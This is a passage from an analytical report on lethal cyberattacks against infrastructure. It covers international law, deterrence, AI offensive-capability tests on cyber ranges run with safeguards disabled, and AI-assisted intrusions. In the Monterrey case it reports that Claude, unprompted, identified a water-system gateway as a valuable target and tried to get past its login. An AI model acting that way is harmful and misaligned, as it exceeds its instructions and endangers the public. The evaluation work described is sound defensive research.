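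So much depends on whether switching something off counts as violent. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found 24 states that had mentioned the question in their published legal positions. Six roughly require physical harm, twelve accept that loss of function can be enough, and six have not taken a side.

Israel has set out the physical-harm view in the most detail. It counts a cyber operation as an attack only if planners expect it to cause death, injury or physical damage. Loss of function matters if it would lead to such damage, for example if cutting the power at a military airfield is likely to make an aircraft crash.

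France rejects the requirement of physical damage and considers an operation an attack if the target stops providing its service, even temporarily or reversibly. Germany does not require physical damage either, and the International Committee of the Red Cross requires only that an operation disable its target. A practical reason for this broader view is that few recorded cyber operations have caused physical harm, but many have stopped something from working.

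The Lieber Institute's *When Red Lines Cross Blue Lines* (2026), an analysis of the intrusions at Polish waterworks, calls the physical-harm view the prevailing one. That may be true among legal scholars. But Biggio and Kastelic count twice as many governments against the view as for it, though most governments have said nothing on the question.

Suppose that, during a war, a hacker stops the pumps at a waterworks that supplies both a barracks and the surrounding city. The pumps are undamaged and will run again in three days. France would call this an attack as soon as the water stopped. Israel would call it an attack if the planners expected residents to become seriously ill, but not if they expected only inconvenience. If Israel did not consider it an attack, its view would leave the planners with no duty to weigh the city's loss of water against the disruption to the barracks.

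The disagreement therefore matters mainly for outages, where deaths are possible but uncertain, and little for a plan to poison a town or blow up a refinery. The Lieber Institute's analysis reduces the disagreement by treating the loss of safe water as a danger to health that planners can predict, citing the World Health Organization's emergency minimum of about 7.5 to 15 litres per person a day.

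Governments similarly disagree about whether data is an object the law can protect, which could decide whether wiping a hospital's records is an attack. Biggio and Kastelic found seven states that treat data this way, two that do not, and two that want further study. Even the two that exclude data accept that deleting it may be an attack if people will foreseeably suffer.

Additional Protocol I also forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians, so a belligerent that threatened to poison a city's water would break the law even if it never tampered with the supply. None of these wartime rules applied to the Polish break-ins, which took place in peacetime.

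### What NATO and the United States declared

Legal thresholds determine how a victim may respond to an attack. Governments have been much less clear about how they would actually respond, which an attacker also wants to know.

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. NATO leaders announced in 2014 that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and that they would decide case by case. They have never published a threshold. Jens Stoltenberg, then the alliance's secretary-general, said that it "must remain purposefully vague", according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The idea is that an adversary who knew the exact threshold could operate just below it, but may stay well below it if unsure. After enough unanswered attacks, however, an adversary may conclude that there is no threshold.

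Several cases have encouraged that conclusion. The Bulwark's *The Attack We Knew Was Coming*, by a retired American general, describes how a flood of malicious traffic in 2007 disrupted Estonia's parliament, banks, broadcasters and emergency communications. NATO founded a research centre in Tallinn afterwards. Albania's prime minister compared cyberattacks in 2022 to a bombing, and his government considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it, according to Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank.

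The response to the sabotage in Poland followed the same pattern. The EU blamed an FSB unit for disruptive operations against Polish infrastructure, including combined heat and power plants. On 13 July 2026 it adopted its largest package of cyber sanctions so far (EEAS, *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem*, 2026). NATO condemned Russia and promised to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing", but its statement did not mention Article 5 (HSToday, *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*). Nobody had died in Poland, so the allies have still not had to decide how they would respond to a deadly attack.

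After a ransomware attack in May 2021 led an American company to shut down a major fuel pipeline, the United States tried to be more specific. In Geneva a month later, Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he said should be off limits to attack by any means. The White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021) records that when a reporter asked about the penalty, Biden said the United States had significant cyber capability and would respond "in the cyber way". Later in the same press conference he said he had made no threats.

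Biden's list was probably too long to be a convincing red line. It included every sector on the official American list, and nobody could expect a serious confrontation over every hacked food company. Biden also seemed to promise less than Koh, who had insisted nine years earlier that a victim need not limit its response to cyber means. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Cyber Red Line Is Prime for Putin Challenge, Experts Say* (2021) reported within two days that specialists expected Russia to test him.

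Biden got some cooperation from Russia for a while. In January 2022 Russia arrested several members of REvil, a prominent ransomware gang. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation ended.

Paul Nakasone, the former head of US Cyber Command, said in Axios' *The Big One* that states know the risks of attacking the United States directly, and that Washington would not necessarily respond "only in cyberspace".

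### Restraint as a calculation

Threats like Nakasone's are meant to change an attacker's arithmetic. In the simplest version, an attack is worth making when

P × B > C + q × R

P is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is the resources needed to prepare and carry out the attack. For punishment, q is the chance of attribution and R is the harm that retaliation would do to the attacker.

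A hypothetical state is considering a peacetime attack on a rival's water supply. The numbers here are illustrative and in arbitrary units. The attack has a 20% chance of success (P = 0.2) and success is worth 100, so the expected benefit is 20. Preparation uses resources worth 10. The state sees a 50% chance that the victim will identify it (q = 0.5), and retaliation would do it 100 in damage, so its expected loss is 10 + 50, or 60. The state holds back because the expected loss exceeds the expected benefit.

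In this case, fear of retaliation deters the attacker. Without it, the attacker would go ahead, spending 10 for an expected gain of 20. It would also go ahead if it could reduce the chance of attribution from 50% to below 10%. If preparation cost 30 instead of 10, however, the attack would make no sense even for someone certain of escaping punishment. An outside observer would see the same restraint in both cases and could easily attribute it to the threat of retaliation when the difficulty of the attack was the cause. AI that takes over some of the skilled labour would raise P and lower C.

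The formula also assumes full retaliation even if the attack fails, whereas governments tend to be lenient about failed attacks. If the victim in this example retaliated only after a successful attack, the expected punishment would fall from 50 to 10. The total cost would then be 20, equal to the expected benefit, so the attacker would expect to break even. Sanctions may be a sensible response to a failed attempt to leave a city without heat, but they make the next attempt look less risky than official warnings suggest.

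For most governments, B is probably small in peacetime. Killing people in another country rarely wins a concession, and an attack uses up access that may have taken years to obtain. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Axios he expected a major attack to hit a few specific targets, because it makes no sense to use the best tools on everything.

### Restraints outside the formula

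R appears as a fixed value in the formula, but nobody can know it in advance. The victim may hit back harder than expected, the attacker may then feel obliged to reply, and either may misread the other's intentions. A cautious leader might decide against an attack that carried a small chance of war, even if the average outcome looked favourable. Fear of war does not prevent accidents, however. Nakasone raised the possibility that a state already inside food or water systems could accidentally cause an outage by losing control of an AI agent. The former officials and security experts whom Axios consulted tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack.

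Moral limits are harder to observe. Planners and operators may refuse to kill civilians, and some governments give lawyers a chance to object. Koh said the United States reviews both its new weapons, including cyber ones, and the specific operations that use them. A refusal to kill civilians would normally stay secret, so the public record is bound to understate this restraint. Attackers can also easily claim restraint they didn't show, and the group that said it had protected workers at the Iranian steelworks had good reason to say so.

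Criminals have a commercial motive to avoid deaths, because deaths attract police and intelligence agencies. The gang that hit the University Hospital in Düsseldorf handed over the decryption key once it learned it had hit a hospital. After the pipeline shutdown in 2021, the group responsible said that it wanted money and had not meant to cause trouble for society. But gangs can abandon this restraint. After the FBI disrupted a gang called BlackCat in December 2023, its administrator dropped most restrictions on targets and encouraged partners to attack hospitals. Two months later, American agencies reported that the gang's most frequent victims were now in health care.

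The formula represents lack of skill as a low P and a high C, but this understates its effect. Most people who might like to poison a water supply have never had a workable attack to weigh up, because they could not get into its systems or would not have known what to change once inside. No threat of retaliation was needed to stop them.

### Did the line hold?

The argument that the red line held is that there is no known mass-casualty cyberattack, even though several states have had skilled hackers for two decades and have been through severe crises and open wars.

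The case against begins with pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a system in peacetime to disrupt it later. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that Microsoft named in 2023. In February 2024 American agencies and several allies warned that the group had broken into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies said that the choice of victims did not fit ordinary espionage, since many had few secrets worth stealing. They concluded with high confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to move into operational technology and disrupt it in a crisis or war.

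China denies this. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva, the Americans present took Chinese officials' remarks as an indirect admission and a warning about US support for Taiwan. The United States seems to prepare in similar ways. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code inside Russia's electricity grid, which President Trump denied.

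Volt Typhoon broke nothing and hurt nobody, so it did not cross a line against killing. But it is evidence against the idea that such attacks are unthinkable, because a government that spends five years inside a water company's network is at least keeping the option open. However, the hackers prepared without striking, which is what we would expect if deterrence were working. Hackers with access to an office network would also need to do much more before they could injure anyone, so it would be wrong to assume that China could have caused deaths whenever it liked.

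Ransomware has very probably killed dozens of patients, but no government has answered those deaths with armed force. Governments have usually responded with indictments and sanctions, and US Cyber Command has run some operations to disrupt gangs' computers. One can defend this milder response because the criminals wanted money and their host governments mostly tolerated them without giving orders, which falls short of the direction or control that makes a state responsible. Biden pressed Putin on this toleration, saying that responsible countries must act against ransomware criminals on their territory. Even so, the red line evidently did not protect people from cyberattacks that kill, and at most it covered deliberate killing by states.

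Wartime attacks on utilities have weakened the red line further. Russian military hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, when the two countries were already fighting in the east, and again in October 2022, as Russian missiles struck the grid. The heating failure in Lviv came in the second winter of the full-scale war. The attacks on American water systems in 2026 came during a war with Iran, the most likely culprit, but according to The Bulwark's article, Washington had not formally blamed anyone. When a government will not name an attacker, q is effectively zero, whatever its intelligence agencies privately believe.

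The case for a red line rests on a fairly narrow claim, that no state is known to have carried out a cyberattack that killed civilians on a large scale. Attacks that only endangered civilians have become familiar, and the attackers have faced few consequences.

### Norm, deterrent or lack of capability

The absence of mass killing by cyberattack could mean that states thought it wrong, feared the response or were unable to do it. The absence alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so failed attempts are more informative.

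If analysts have read the code and the evidence correctly, some attackers have already been willing to put lives at risk. Attackers' mistakes or the work of defenders seem to have prevented harm to people in the 2016 Kyiv blackout, at the Saudi plant and in the 2020 attempt on Israel's water supply, rather than a norm or a fear of retaliation. The Israeli case is especially strong evidence of this, because Israel was plainly able to retaliate. According to the Washington Post, it disrupted computers at an Iranian port a few weeks later, a fairly mild response to an alleged attempt at mass poisoning.

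The war in Ukraine since 2022 comes close to a natural experiment on whether norms or fear of retaliation prevent lethal cyberattacks. Russia was already bombing power stations and killing civilians, so it can hardly have felt bound by a norm against doing the same with software. It also had little extra retaliation to fear from a country that was already fighting back as hard as it could. Yet the known cyberattacks caused only limited outages, and missiles did most of the damage to the grid. The most likely explanation is that it is hard to kill people with code and Russia had easier ways to do it.

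The evidence for deterrence is stronger among the most capable states in peacetime. Russia has cut power in Ukraine but not in the United States, although its hackers have reached American energy companies. China's long wait is also evidence of deterrence. But the attack on Poland, a NATO member, suggests that deterrence is weaker when the attacker expects sanctions in response.

Of the possible explanations, the idea that a norm restrained states by itself has the least evidence. No public case shows a state holding back from a cyberattack that would have killed civilians when it had the ability, stood to gain and would have escaped punishment. Norms may still matter indirectly, because a victim can more easily gather allies and impose sanctions when the attacker has broken a rule it had accepted.

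On balance, a few powerful states seem to have held back from lethal cyberattacks because they deter one another, and nearly everyone else because they lack the capability. Better evidence could change that judgement. Planning documents or defectors might reveal which operations officials cancelled and why. Repeated lethal attempts against weak countries, with none against strong ones, would support the deterrence explanation. If attempts spread to less skilled groups as better tools became available, that would suggest that difficulty had been the main barrier. Deaths are too rare to settle the matter, so researchers would need a record of attempts, including those that engineers or safety systems stopped, but governments and companies keep most of those secret.

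## What AI adds to an attack, measured in controlled tests

Researchers who cannot see records of real attempts can stage attacks themselves and count how many succeed. Many of these tests use a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence safely. The testers give an AI model a goal and some tools, leave it to work alone, and record how far it gets.

Other tests measure uplift, the improvement that AI gives a person over what the same person could do without it. Nobody can attempt the same puzzle for the first time twice, so researchers assign people at random to a group with AI or a group without it and subtract one result from the other:

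uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

If 40% of the first group and 25% of the second finish a task, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

So far the evidence is strongest for the early stages of an attack, where the target is an ordinary office network. There is less evidence for the stages closer to machinery, and a larger share of it comes from companies that sell security services, which benefit when infrastructure operators worry about AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), runs the best-documented ranges. The most striking results on industrial systems come from two companies that sell security services, the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and Frenos, the company behind the October planning test.

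### Finding a target and getting in

Controlled tests provide little evidence of how well AI finds targets, because the testers usually supply one. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already scout networks and sift large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts, but this is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. The attackers who hit American water systems in July 2026 needed little help finding targets, because the systems they hit were open to the internet.

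There is much more evidence about how well AI can break into computer systems. Testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the challenges AISI rates as expert level. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a new model from the American developer Anthropic succeeded at 73% of them.

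AISI also estimates the length of task that models can handle, measured by how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is unclear by how much, because the test suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

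Finding a flaw in a program is easier when the program is running. XBOW, which tests clients' security by attacking it, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer weaknesses than an earlier Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But the model did worse without the running system than without the source code. An attacker targeting an unusual industrial controller may therefore still need to obtain one or something very similar.

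The model is also only part of the attacking system. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos completed a break-in to a live network, until other models matched it with the help of a cheap harness. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, passes back the results and keeps it on task. The test involved no industrial equipment, but it suggests that a ranking of models can go out of date without anyone releasing a new model.

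### Crossing an office network

Once inside a network, an attacker has to move from one computer to another and gain more control. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, to test whether AI models can do this. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours, and the model starts with access to the network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

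AISI's later tests used a newer version of Mythos Preview. They also used an industrial range called "Cooling Tower" and then a much harder office network called "Zero Energy". A dash in the table marks a range that was not part of the comparison.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
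| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Not solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds three times out of ten could plausibly have a true rate between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones might be luck. The results on Zero Energy are less uncertain, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than one chance in twenty of succeeding twelve times in a row.

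Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it has no power equipment. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built the simulation with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network has three separately administered parts, and the models had to take control of the research part.

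AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range that, unlike earlier ones, had no weak route planted for the model to find, and that had stronger security controls. AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but OpenAI's two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Given only the objective, the models formed hypotheses about the systems in their way, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

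GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Most headlines reported the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, shortly before its release. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months spent building the test, which some coverage compared with the five-hour run, do not show how long human attackers would have taken to pass it.

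The comparison may also overstate the gap between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, but AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. AISI counts only eleven of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs because an unrelated technical fault ended one early.

Several features made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-run company. Automated security software was running, but no security team was watching. One built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A network setup mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems sooner than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, so the test is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. AISI had also disabled the models'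 cyber safeguards, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not show how the public versions would perform.

### Reaching the control system

An attacker who controls the office network still has to get into the plant's operational technology (OT). Cooling Tower tests this by simulating a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Part of the attack takes place on ordinary IT.

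In April the early version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck on the IT part. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT, since it never reached the controls. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 failed in the same way.

The later version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts in May. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes it as much stronger than the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. Its successes show that a model could successfully attack the simulated controls once it had got past the IT systems. They do not show that it could do the same at a working plant, because the range was small and undefended, and simulated equipment does not jam, leak or behave differently from its documentation.

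Booz Allen tested AI models on real equipment and published the results in October 2026. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated laboratory. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, tried other approaches when blocked, and got from a breach at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes. 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達*, a Japanese report on the same test, describes a factory set-up in which the models moved a robot arm.

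Accounts differ on what the headline figure of 16 minutes covers. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, includes moving equipment, while Townsend uses the figure only for reaching the control network. In both accounts, timing began after the attacker had breached the edge of the network. At a well-protected plant, that first breach could take much longer than everything the firm timed.

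Booz Allen designed the eight scenarios for its own laboratory, so they are not a representative sample of plants. The models scored perfectly, so harder scenarios would have been needed to find the limits of their abilities. The laboratory was also isolated, with no staff on shift who might have noticed a machine behaving oddly. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject too. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), its report on the separate test of 18 models, urges the United States to speed up AI-based defence and set binding deadlines for infrastructure operators to prepare, which would probably create work for firms like Booz Allen. Even so, the laboratory test is the best evidence here that a model's control over a network can turn into control over a physical object.

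### Planning an attack on a particular plant

An attacker who reaches a controller still needs a plan that suits the plant, and Frenos tested whether models could write one. The company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. It gave the models information about possible targets and asked them to put together the steps to a set objective.

Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, but Sabin reports that the rest varied widely. Three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, so chance could not explain gaps this large. Frenos did not name the models, so other researchers cannot repeat the comparison.

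The 90% figure describes plans on paper. If a plan has seven steps and each has a 90% chance of working when tried, the whole plan works about 48% of the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). A real attacker might recover from a failed step or lose access because of it, and a planning test measures neither.

Frenos also supplied information that an attacker would have to find or steal. Getting it may be easier than it seems because, as Assante and Lee noted in 2015, engineering documents are often on the office network. A model that can take over that network could collect what another model needs for its plan. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the company's harness was relatively simple and that a better one might have raised the scores.

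Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that a September 2026 test found Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against programmable logic controllers (PLCs) used by water utilities and other industries. This test is closer to the July attacks than any test on a simulated office network, because the July attackers also targeted PLCs. But Claude's help counts as uplift only if people without it would have done worse or taken longer. An attacker who found a weakness in a PLC would also still have much to do before they could make a dangerous change to the process it controls. A day after Jones's article, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, judged that the situation was not yet disastrous.

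A 48-hour industrial security competition in 2025, entered by more than 1,000 teams, allows a rough comparison between AI and people. It tested skills such as analysing malicious software and working out how unfamiliar programs function. An AI agent briefly took first place and had solved 32 of the 34 challenges when its operators paused it halfway through. It finished sixth, and the three best human teams solved 33. Defenders use these skills as much as attackers do, and none of them requires knowing the physical limits of particular equipment, such as how much pressure a pipe can withstand.

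### Moving equipment and endangering people

An intruder who can command a robot arm's controller can move the arm without defeating any protection, but the arm could injure a worker only if it moved while someone was within reach. Factories normally try to prevent this with fences, sensors and separate safety controls that stop the machine when a person comes close. Booz Allen's result shows that a model could command a machine, but a different experiment would be needed to show that it could also get past these protections.

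The other tests have the same gap. A plan can count as complete without evidence that it would overcome a relief valve, and an office network has no such safety equipment to overcome. No reported result involved defeating a safety instrumented system. The skilled intruders who got into one at the Saudi plant in 2017 apparently shut the plant down by mistake, which suggests that defeating these systems is hard.

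AI could still make injuries more likely without getting any better at that step. In the first section's illustration, five conditions each stopped nine in ten attempts, so one attempt in 100,000 injured somebody. Suppose AI raises the share of attempts that get past each of the first two conditions, access and reach into OT, from one in ten to one in two, and changes nothing else. One attempt in 4,000 would then injure somebody, 25 times as many as before. The plant's own protections would still stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts that reach its equipment, but one attempt in four would reach it, up from one in 100.

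### How much AI helps a person

The best measurement of uplift comes from *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research institute. Researchers gave half of the 157 participants, whose skill levels varied, access to AI. The tasks included finding and exploiting weaknesses, and attempting three attack chains from start to finish. The AI tools included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two Claude models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

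AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest chain, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences in whole-chain completion were not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could have produced differences of that size.

A trial this small can easily miss a real effect. Suppose, for illustration, that it had 80 novices, 40 in each group, and that about 30% finished. Even if AI made no difference, the groups' completion rates could easily differ by up to 20 points. An uplift of 18 points would then be too small to distinguish from chance, although it would matter a great deal if it were real. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, so completion rates there could not show much uplift either.

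AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it improved their work at every stage. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant. They are also hard to interpret, because any weaker novices who finished only with AI's help were probably slow, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

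Half the participants with AI had the models refuse to help at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times, so refusals seriously slowed down about one AI user in five. The trial therefore measured the help that people could get from models with safeguards, whereas AISI's tests on Zero Energy measured what models could do without safeguards.

The trial ended in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its tasks did not include running a plant. Its estimates are probably too low for the strongest models of late 2026. If a model can cross a hardened network when given only a goal, a novice with an unrestricted copy might do nearly as well as the model alone. The novice would still have to set the model up, get it into a real target and recognise when it had gone wrong. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so the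 size of that effect is a guess.

### What cyber ranges leave out

The most important limitation of these ranges is that no one tries to stop the attack. In the April tests, the models were not penalised for actions that would have triggered alerts, whereas a real intruder who triggers alerts may be removed from the network. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, but alert defenders might prevent any further attempts after the first failure.

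Some evidence suggests that AI has improved much less at evading detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, gives GPT-6 Astra 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes on the Zero Energy range, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Nobody was monitoring that range, so it tested the skills that had improved but not the ability to evade detection. Irregular also found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

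For that reason, the jump on Zero Energy probably overstates how much more dangerous the newer models are to a large power company with a security team on duty. It may be a fair estimate of the added danger to a town waterworks where nobody monitors the network. Such places are also weaker than Zero Energy in other ways, and July's attackers got into many of them without crossing an office network.

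Ranges can also make AI look weaker than it is. AISI limited the models to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. On Zero Energy, the models had no internet access, and the small network gave them fewer ways in. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks models could do better with better harnesses, bigger budgets or a person steering them.

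AISI plans to add defenders to the ranges, which would fix the first of these problems. The ranges would still not capture the variety of real plants, because a simulation contains only the hazards its designers thought to include. A model might do well in a simulation because it knows how such systems usually work, then fail at a plant where someone rewired a pump and never updated the drawings.

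### Expertise, time and cost

The tests show that AI can supply most of the expertise needed to cross an office network, at least one without active defenders. The evidence from Zero Energy is strongest because the models had to invent part of the attack. Cooling Tower and the Booz Allen test extend this finding to simple control systems, but with fewer attempts and under easier conditions. None of the tests shows that AI can replace the engineer who knows which change would make a particular process dangerous and which protection would stop it.

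The measured time savings are also on office networks, where work that might take a skilled person days now takes a model less than a day, and the model can continue overnight. The published timings leave out Assante and Lee's second stage, building and testing an attack for one plant, which could take months. AI may shorten the design work in that stage, but it cannot speed up the delivery of a turbine or the filling of a tank.

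Computing has become a minor expense. The median run on Zero Energy cost $168, less than most companies would pay a security specialist for a day's work. That excludes the cost of getting a model without safeguards, a way into the target, and copies of industrial equipment to practise on. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a poorly protected utility doesn't need the practice equipment, so their total cost may now be very low. Causing a specific explosion probably does require it, and computing was never the main cost of that kind of attack.

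## AI in recorded intrusions against infrastructure

Attackers have begun to use AI on live networks. The two best-documented cases involving infrastructure are a break-in at a Mexican water utility and a campaign against Siemens controllers in the United States, both in 2026. Nobody has reported that either disrupted a physical process.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including banks and chemical manufacturers. The group sought information rather than control of machinery. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude's output sometimes included false findings.

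### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security, a young security company, recovered a large collection of the attacker's own material in late February. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area, so Gambit asked Dragos for help with that part of the investigation.

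Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. The attacker had shown no interest in operational technology (OT) and gave Claude no instructions about it. Claude came across an industrial gateway, a server that passes data between plant equipment and the office network. It identified the server as a possible route to the equipment that runs the water system and rated it a valuable target. It then studied the maker's documentation and tried to get past the login. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had entered the OT network.

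The attacker met the first of the five conditions for injuring someone by the direct route (access) but not the second (reach into OT). The gateway's software can control equipment as well as monitor it, so a successful login might have let the attacker send commands. The attacker would still have had to meet the other three conditions.

Claude planned the intrusion and wrote most of the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote ran to 17,000 lines and was based entirely on publicly known techniques. When a tool failed, Claude revised it, and Dragos estimates that this reduced days or weeks of development to hours. However, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports Gambit's finding that the attacker compromised several of the victim organisations manually.

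The extent of the wider campaign is disputed. Gambit counts nine government agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations as well as the utility. According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach. Their denials do not directly concern the water utility, where Dragos could examine the attacker's files.

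Dragos thinks the case matters mainly because far more attackers can break into office networks than know anything about OT. A data thief might once have passed the gateway without recognising it. Now that AI can identify such systems for them, some thieves will take an interest, as this one did. Others will presumably leave the systems alone, because tampering with a city's water attracts police attention and offers no obvious profit.

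Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". The Monterrey intrusion is weak evidence for that, because it ended at a login page, before the attackers needed to know how the water system worked. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, written for WaterISAC, the American water sector's information-sharing body, says AI-enabled attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but already make common weaknesses quicker and easier to exploit.

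### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the United States. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes how the attackers searched for controllers that were open to the internet and either outdated or badly protected, and disguised their scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies also reported that the attackers were reading and changing data on controllers, whereas the attacker in Monterrey never reached one.

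The attackers mainly targeted six sectors: critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies added that defence manufacturers use the same controllers and could become targets too.

The agencies inferred that the activity was "likely intended" as long-term reconnaissance to help the attackers refine their tools and prepare to disrupt infrastructure later. That would make it a form of pre-positioning, like the Chinese operations described earlier. But changing data on a controller can serve several purposes, and the agencies listed reconnaissance and testing as well as preparation for an attack.

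The warning covers some models that Siemens makes for safety functions. The agencies listed tampering with emergency shutdown systems as a possible consequence and said it could endanger workers, but they did not report that anyone had done it.

The agencies named no country or group. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, notes that a federal warning in July had said Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting PLCs from several makers, including Siemens. That makes Iran an obvious suspect, but the agencies did not make the connection in their August advisory. They also did not identify the AI models involved or explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. They may have had good evidence that they could not publish, but outsiders have to take the finding on trust. Dragos, by contrast, described the kind of files behind its conclusions about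 Monterrey.

### New capability or less need for skill

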